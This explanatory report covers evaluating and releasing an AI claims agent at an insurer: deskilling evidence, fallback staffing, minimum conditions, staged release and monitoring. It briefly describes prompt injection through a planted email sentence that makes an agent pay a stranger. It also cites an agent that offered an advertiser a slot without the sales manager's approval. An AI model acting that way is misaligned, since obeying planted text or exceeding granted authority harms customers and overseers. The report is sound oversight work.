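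Yet developers did not later undo a larger share of changes. Nor were they more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If thinner review had let through a lot of bad code, at least one of these measures should have shown it.

However, developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem and decides that removing the change is the best remedy. The reversion rate therefore leaves out undiscovered defects, defects repaired with a further change, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also warn that the company may have applied its "AI-written" label mostly to safer changes. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage.

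Reviewers elsewhere are also writing fewer comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable use of AI, and to 46% for the rest.

The insurer's closest equivalent to a reversion rate is the share of decisions it reopens. This share would be low if most customers believed their refusal letters, even if many of the refusals were wrong. The insurer should therefore judge its reviewers by how many planted errors they catch.

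### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers have worried about the second job, taking over, for decades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this deprives people of the practice they need to take over.

Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the plant, which operators of manual plants used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators usually take over when something has gone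 wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

An organisation may not notice the loss of manual skills in the first years after it automates. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the time, using skills that their successors would never acquire. The insurer's current handlers settled claims by hand before it introduced the agent, but someone hired in 2028 may never have settled one from start to finish. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

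Not all of this applies to insurance. A handler doesn't have to react within seconds, and a claim for a burst pipe is no harder to assess when the provider's servers fail. Handlers also keep using some of their judgement when they review escalated claims. But these reviews give them no practice in the routine steps, such as searching for a policy or setting up a payment, which make up most of the work in an outage.

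### Evidence that skills fade

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

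This could mean that the doctors had come to rely on the AI, but nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, for instance if doctors used it on those most likely to have adenomas. Detection may also have been falling already or varied with the season. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline, but a comparison of two three-month periods can't rule out these explanations.

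A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After the researchers allowed for differences between patients, these doctors showed no clear lasting gain once the AI was removed, but they did not fall below their starting point.

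A strength of the Norwegian trial is that it planned a period after the AI's removal, but the trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in that period. The two studies' margins of error overlap, so both are compatible with a modest loss of skill. AI can also help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko and colleagues linked training with AI to better performance later, though they studied only six endoscopists.

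Neither trial fully tests Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors still did the colonoscopies themselves and the AI only pointed things out. The claims agent does the whole job for most claims, so handlers lose far more practice than the doctors did.

People can also perform worse immediately after losing AI help, before any skill has had time to fade. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, some participants worked through 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the last three problems, against 77% for people who had never had it. An earlier version found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had screened out weak participants less effectively in the AI group.

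About ten minutes with a chatbot can't erase a person's knowledge of fractions, so the effect probably comes from effort or habit. People who had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not have caused this difference. They also had no stake in the answers, unlike a handler with a customer on the phone. Still, an insurer whose AI agent stops in the middle of the day should expect work to be slow for the first hour.

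### How many people a manual service needs

At 12 minutes each, the 500 claims delayed by a four-hour outage take 100 hours, so clearing them within the four hours takes

100 hours ÷ 4 hours = 25 trained people.

Running the claims service without the agent would also take 25 handlers, because a day's 1,000 claims take 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days. An insurer that wants no delay during an outage therefore has to keep as many trained people as it had before automation. Its present handlers can clear 100 claims a day, which is the work of two and a half full-time people.

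The table shows the effect of practice, on the illustrative assumption that a handler who is out of practice takes 18 minutes per claim.

| Full-time handlers | Claims cleared in four hours, in practice | Claims cleared in four hours, out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (present staff) | 50 | 33 |
| 10 | 200 | 133 |
| 25 | 500 | 333 |

If a tenth of claims are urgent, the present staff can just clear those 50 in time, provided they are in practice and postpone their review work. If they are out of practice, they would leave 17 urgent customers waiting. The simple program described earlier would settle 150 claims through a web form, reducing the number of staff needed to clear everything from 25 to 18.

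Most insurers will find it cheaper to train reserve staff than to employ 25 handlers who have little to do. Former handlers who now work in complaints or sales could help for an afternoon, but they could not leave their own jobs for 12 working days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension. The insurer therefore needs a separate plan for long outages, using temporary staff or a replacement model.

### What to keep in place

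Written procedures should contain what people forget when they stop doing a job: which system holds which record, who may approve a payment, and which claims come first. Bainbridge warned that procedures can't cover every possibility, and called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The insurer can test its procedures by asking a new handler to use them to settle ten old claims and noting where the handler gets stuck. It should keep a copy that staff can open when the main systems are down.

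Handlers also need direct access to the customers' emails, the policies and the payment system. After automation, an insurer may cancel little-used logins to save on licences, or let staff see claims only through the agent's screen. Either change could leave 25 trained people unable to handle claims in an outage. Handlers also need a record of how far the agent had got with each unfinished claim.

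Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by taking manual control for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator where that is impractical. The insurer could give each member of a ten-person reserve one hour of practice a week, enough for five ordinary claims. At £30 an hour, this costs £300 a week. The handler should decide each claim before seeing the agent's decision. Comparing the two decisions provides an independent check on the agent, and timing the handlers shows whether 12 minutes per claim is still realistic. For rare events such as a storm, the insurer can use past claims in the test copy of the system as the simulator.

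Somebody on every shift needs the authority to switch the agent off, and everyone should know who it is. This person should be able to stop payments and refusals immediately, without asking a manager or finding an engineer. The insurer can agree some triggers in advance, such as a doubling of the hourly refusal rate, but should also let this person stop the agent on suspicion alone. An unnecessary one-hour stop delays 125 claims. Clearing them by hand takes 25 hours and costs £750 in staff time.

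The person on duty will hesitate to use the switch if they know that no one can take over the agent's work, because stopping the agent on a suspicion would leave every customer waiting. The insurer should therefore include the switch in its outage drills. In each drill, the person on duty stops the agent without warning the claims handlers, and the drill ends only when the handlers have settled the first claims by hand.

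## The decision to adopt and the stages of release

The insurer now has test results, a worksheet of failures, a set of safeguards and a rehearsed fallback. It must use these to decide whether to adopt the claims agent, adopt it with less authority, delay adoption or reject it.

### Why a weighted total misleads

A serious weakness can be hidden by the obviousaggregation method, which is to score each finding, weight the scores and add them up. Suppose an insurer scores two agents from 0 to 10 on speed (weighted 30%), cost (25%), accuracy (25%) and resistance to prompt injection (20%). Agent A scores 10, 10, 9 and 2, and Agent B scores 7 on everything. Agent A wins by 8.15 to 7, although its low resistance to prompt injection means that a sentence planted in an email can make it pay a stranger.

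Giving security more weight would not solve the problem, because a high security score could then offset poor accuracy. A formula that penalises low scores may not be enough either. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, combines four scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. With the weights above, Agent A would score 7.06 and still rank first. Bousetouane adds "hard blocks" to prevent this. A critical safety failure, for example, keeps the total below the level needed for release, however good the other scores are. Missing evidence also blocks release. Bousetouane works for the company behind this index, but the argument does not depend on the product.

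Minimum conditions achieve the same thing more simply, because a component must meet all of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to live work, with higher levels for agents that have more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

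The four decisions then follow:

- Adopt if the component meets every condition with the authority it would have in normal work.
- Adopt with less authority if it meets them only for some cases, or only with a person's approval.
- Delay if evidence is missing, or if a known change would probably correct a failure.
- Refuse if it fails a condition and no affordable change would help.

A score is still useful for choosing among components that meet all the conditions. The list of conditions should be short, since turning every preference into a condition may rule out every component.

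### The claims agent's results

Suppose the insurer switches to a newer model, tests the agent without the fixed rules on 3,000 random past claims, and finds one harmful error, a refusal.

| Minimum condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 harmful error in 1,000 claims | 1 error in 3,000 | Not shown |
| The same limit for claims in Polish | No errors in 60 claims | Not shown |
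| No disruption longer than four hours | The fallback took over within ten minutes in a drill | Met |
| No email can redirect a payment or extract another customer's data | The payment system pays only accounts on record, the login opens only the current policy, and replies follow templates | Met |
| The person on duty can stop the agent at once | Tested in the same drill | Met |

The agent's measured error rate is a third of the 0.1% limit. But with one error in the test, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 4.7/3,000, or 0.16%, which is above the limit. GLM-5.2, one of the 16 systems in *READY or Not*, narrowly failed in the same way. With human review of 10.9% of cases, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, above the target of 76%, but the lower bound was 72.5%.

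For Polish claims, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5%. The insurer would need 3,000 of these claims without an error to show that it meets the limit, which would take 150 working days at 20 claims a day. It can leave Polish claims with its handlers, which takes four hours of work a day, or openly accept a looser limit for these claims.

For the other claims the insurer has three options.

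**The insurer could test more claims.** The agent would pass if 1,750 claims were added to the old test and it made no further errors. But allowing this second chance raises the probability of passing an agent whose true error rate is exactly at the limit from 5% to 7.6%. A fresh test of 6,300 claims that allows at most two errors avoids this increase. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000 would pass it 65% of the time. Running the model for this test would cost $1,890 at the illustrative price of 30 cents a claim.

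**The insurer could add fixed rules and retest the agent.** Suppose the agent refused the claim because it missed a renewal and treated the policy as lapsed. A rule that compares dates would have caught this. But the insurer's staff wrote the rule after seeing the error, so the error still counts and the agent needs a fresh test. It would pass that test 99% of the time if the rules stop 80% of harmful errors, but 73% of the time if they stop only a seventh, as in the hospital simulation.

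The organisation could require a person to approve every payment. If 800 of the day's 1,000 claims end in payment, this would take ten handlers at six minutes a claim, and it would not catch wrong refusals like the one in the test. Reviewing the 200 refusals instead would take two and a half handlers. Even if every harmful error were a refusal, reviewers would have to catch 37% of them to bring the upper bound on the rate of harmful errors down to 0.1%. The online workers who checked emissions figures caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules.

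The best choice is to add the rules, run the fresh test, and give the agent less authority at first, even if it passes. A test that checks only the decision and the amount can miss other mistakes. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), agents passed 92.8% of technical checks but only 69.7% of organisational ones, such as whether an agent had the authority to make a promise. One agent rebuilt an advertising schedule correctly but offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed.

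*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, gives stricter advice. It sorts uses of agents into assist, pilot, automate and avoid, and lists autonomous payment under "avoid", alongside dismissing staff. That is sound advice for an agent with free access to a company's bank account, but the case against autonomous payment is weaker here because the insurer's payment system limits the amount, the recipient and the hourly total. An insurer that is still uneasy can permanently keep human approval for every payment.

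### How organisations release agents now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on current practice. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check results. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test questions with known answers.

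Teams often released agents to their own employees first, because errors there do less harm and experts are nearby. One team let its agent read the live system and write bug reports but not change anything. Some teams had a model score each answer, sent the low-scoring answers to experts and checked a random share of the high-scoring ones. A team working on insurance approvals learned of errors only through delayed consequences such as financial losses, so the claims insurer has good reason to do its own checking.

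Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The 74% figure comes from 31 answers, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a later and smaller study of software development, draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies. The most advanced use in production was an assistant at seven companies, an agent with a limited task at four, and several agents working together at one.

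*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank released an agent for card deliveries. The bank launched each version to 1% of traffic and then increased the share. It dropped weak versions based on their test scores, and versions that scored higher also tended to satisfy customers more. The agent passes a conversation to a person when it lacks data or confidence, and none of the bank's agents makes irrevocable decisions about credit. This is the bank's own account, and it reports customer satisfaction but not the rate of harmful errors.

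Two medical pilots in Utah move from one stage to the next after a set number of cases. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, and a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and a random sample of about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages for Nolla Health's AI, which writes new acne prescriptions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

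Stages of this length can reveal gross faults but not rare ones. After 250 correct renewals, the true error rate could still be 1.2%. Despite the staged design, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) acknowledges.

### Four stages for the claims agent

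Engineers call the first stage below "shadow mode" and the second a "canary release". The numbers are illustrative. Polish claims stay with the handlers at every stage.

| Stage | What the agent does | Enter when | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen running | Decides every claim, but nothing leaves the test copy and handlers settle all claims as before | The agent meets every condition except those on error rates | It makes at most 12 harmful errors in 20,000 claims | It exceeds 12 errors |
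| Small share | Handles 50 claims a day, and a handler approves each decision | The agent has also passed the fresh test | 20 working days pass with no double or misdirected payment, and staff know why handlers overruled each rejected decision | One payment goes to a wrong account |
| Wider use | Handles 300 claims a day and pays up to £100 alone, while handlers approve larger payments and all refusals | Handlers can clear the approvals every day | 40 working days pass without an alarm from monitoring | Random checks find two harmful errors within 20 working days |
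| More authority | Handles all claims and pays up to £500 alone, while a person approves large refusals | The fallback and the handlers have coped with a drill at full volume | This is the last stage | Either of the previous two alarms occurs |

Unseen running takes about 20 working days and puts no customer at risk. *The Integrator Advantage* calls it the most important discipline because it reveals missing data, needless escalations and corrections that employees had been making without telling anyone. At the limit of 1 harmful error in 1,000 claims, the agent would make about 20 in 20,000, so 12 or fewer gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below the limit. A month of claims covers only one season, so this stage doesn't replace the test on a year of past claims. It also can't show how customers react to the agent's letters.

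The second stage is meant to find faults that arise when real money moves. It is too short to measure the error rate again, since 1,000 claims without an error would show only that the rate is below 0.3%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says that, for an agent that can change records, approving each action may be safer than letting the agent act alone on a small share of cases. It also requires a stop condition written in advance and a person with the authority to apply it. A changed version counts as a new candidate, so if staff rewrite the prompt on day 15, the 20 days start again.

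*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends recording how often handlers agree with the agent, how often they overrule it, and whether its performance is stable across shifts and teams. High agreement is weak evidence that the agent performs well unless handlers also catch the wrong decisions that the insurer plants among the claims.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) treats each promotion as reversible. If the agent starts taking unsupported actions, it goes back to running unseen until new evidence justifies another release. The insurer can move the agent back only if it still has people to settle the claims. It needed 25 handlers before it introduced the agent, and if it lets most of them go during the third stage, it can no longer return the agent to the first.

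### Adjusting reliance as evidence accumulates

The stages are a simple case of a more general method. Samani and Atkeson (2026) argue in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that, as evidence about a language model's performance builds up, a system should change how much it relies on the model. Engineers have long treated noisy sensors this way, giving less weight to those that have been less accurate.

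They list six things a system can change. Applied to the claims service, these are:

- who does a task (handlers keep the Polish claims)
- how much weight the model's answer gets when there is other information
- when to ask the model at all (a simple program may settle the easy claims)
- how often to check its answers
- whether an answer already in use stays in use (staff can cancel payments that are waiting in a batch)
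- which options it may choose from (the payment limit rises from £100 to £500).

An organisation can make each change only if it has something else to rely on. For example, an insurer with no handlers and no second model can't reduce its reliance on the agent, whatever the evidence shows.

The evidence also has to stay current. If the insurer stops checking a kind of claim because the agent has always handled it correctly, it won't notice when the agent starts making mistakes. Samani and Atkeson advise continuing to check a random sample, estimating reliability again after each model update, and giving older results less weight if performance may drift. Studies of the method are few, as they acknowledge, and mostly concern robots and automated searches for good designs. One study compared a system that tested a model's suggestions before relying on them with one that always used them. The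 system that tested them did as well when the suggestions helped and better when they did harm.

### Barriers against rare, severe errors

Adjusting reliance works poorly for errors that are rare and very costly, because the evidence arrives too late. To show by testing that the agent sends money to a wrong account less than once in a million claims, the insurer would need three million claims without such an error. At 1,000 claims a day and 250 working days a year, that would take 12 years.

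Samani and Atkeson propose a barrier that someone has verified independently and that works however often the model is wrong. In their example, an older model, GPT-4, planned how a robot should rearrange blocks. Only 40 of its first 100 plans were valid. When GPT-4 judged a later set of plans, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. A conventional program that checks each plan against the rules of the task lets the robot carry out only valid plans.

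The insurer's payment system can pay only accounts on the policy record. This limit can be such a barrier once someone has tried a forbidden payment with the agent's login and seen it fail. The insurer also has to control who can change the account on record.

No program can verify that an agent is right to refuse a claim for a flooded house. Where wrong actions can't be blocked automatically, a system can still limit how often they happen by asking a person whenever the model's scores leave more than one plausible option. Staff set the cut-off for what counts as plausible using past cases with known answers, so the limit holds only if new cases resemble those. Because the limit doesn't cover how large the errors are, a person should also approve every refusal of a large claim, however confident the agent appears.

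### Monitoring after release

If the agent's rate of harmful errors rises to 0.5% (five a day), a handler who checks 50 random claims a day takes four days on average to find the first one, but the wait varies widely. The handler has a 37% chance of finding nothing in four days and a 5% chance of finding nothing in 12. If the handler recognises only 80% of errors, the average wait is five days.

One error is also weak evidence that anything has changed, because an agent with an error rate of 1 in 3,000 would produce one in the sample about every 60 working days. The stages therefore raise the alarm at two sampled errors in 20 working days, which would happen in about 4% of such periods with an unchanged agent. At an error rate of 0.5%, the second sampled error appears after eight days on average, by which time the agent has made about 40 errors in total.

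The insurer can detect a decline sooner by checking more claims or by choosing them better. Suppose the 200 riskiest claims, such as refusals and claims with long email chains, contain four of the five daily errors. Each check takes 12 minutes at £30 an hour.

| Claims checked each day | Daily cost | Average wait for the first error | Harmful errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | £300 | 4 days | 20 |
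| 200 at random | £1,200 | 1 day | 5 |
| 50 from the 200 riskiest | £300 | 1 day | 5 |
| 40 from the 200 riskiest and 10 from the other 800 | £300 | 1.2 days | 6 |

The third option is as fast as the second at a quarter of the cost, but it would never reveal a new fault among the 800 ordinary claims. The fourth is the best compromise. It checks one in five of the risky claims and one in 80 of the ordinary ones, so to estimate the overall error rate, the insurer has to count each error found among the risky claims as five and each error found among the ordinary ones as 80.

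Automatic signals take less work to collect but are less sensitive. If the agent normally refuses 200 claims a day, the number varies by about 13 from day to day through chance alone, so a sudden doubling would stand out but five extra wrong refusals would not. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also recommends watching for changes in which tools an agent calls. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every test and still lose its users, so a fall in use is worth investigating too. If handlers stop opening the agent's drafts, they may have noticed a problem and not reported it.

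### Events that reopen the decision

An approval applies to the component the insurer tested, for the work it was tested on. "READY or Not" distinguishes changes that require a new calculation, those that require staff to mark old runs again, and those that require new runs.

| Event | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or toolkit | Run the tests again and return to unseen running |
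| New tool or permission | Redo the worksheet and the security checks, and require approval for the new action at first |
| New provider terms, price or owner | Check the exit plan, data rules and costs again, with no new runs if the component is unchanged |
| Incident, at the insurer or at another user of the same component | Suspend the affected action until staff know the cause |
| New kind of claim or customer | Test on those claims before the agent handles them |
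| Stricter limit on errors | Recalculate from the existing results, and test more claims if they are too few |

Switching to a better model can break a working component. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model failed to look up customers' data before replying, because the prompt did not include an explicit instruction to do so. Adding one instruction solved the problem, and the new version then did better on most tests. Nubank runs its full set of tests before any change of model.

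A minor change doesn't need all four stages. If a new prompt alters only the greeting, the insurer can limit testing to its regression test and a few days of unseen running. The insurer should decide in advance who may call a change minor, and that person should not be the one who wants to release it.

### The cost of too much caution

Delaying release also does harm. The insurer's handlers make harmful errors in 4 claims out of 1,000, while the agent's measured rate is 1 in 3,000. Over 20 working days, the handlers would make about 80 harmful errors and the agent about seven. At £300 per error, the difference is £22,000, or about £275,000 over a year. Even if the agent's error rate were at its upper bound of 0.16%, it would make fewer than half as many harmful errors as the handlers.

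Even with those figures, an insurer has reason to release the agent in stages, because 3,000 past claims are weak evidence of what could happen on the worst day, when a bad prompt or a successful attack could affect every claim at once. The stages limit how much the insurer can lose while it learns about such faults. This protection justifies a few months of partial use, but not a year of further meetings about an agent that has met its conditions.

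Strict controls can also push staff towards tools that nobody has assessed. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that if a person has to register each agent before it can run, staff will skip registration or run agents outside the approved system to avoid the queue. The paper gives no measurements to support this, but the incentive is easy to see. A handler with 40 claims to settle and no approved tool may paste a customer's medical letter into a personal chatbot account. The insurer would then have an AI component with no tests, no log and no agreement on data.

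A quick route for low-risk uses reduces the temptation. The insurer could take no more than a week to approve a tool that only summarises emails, provided that an acceptable contract covers the data and a handler still reads the original emails. For the claims agent and anything else that acts on its own, the insurer should set a date by which the assessment must end in one of the four decisions. If the insurer decides to delay, it should name the missing evidence and the person responsible for getting it.
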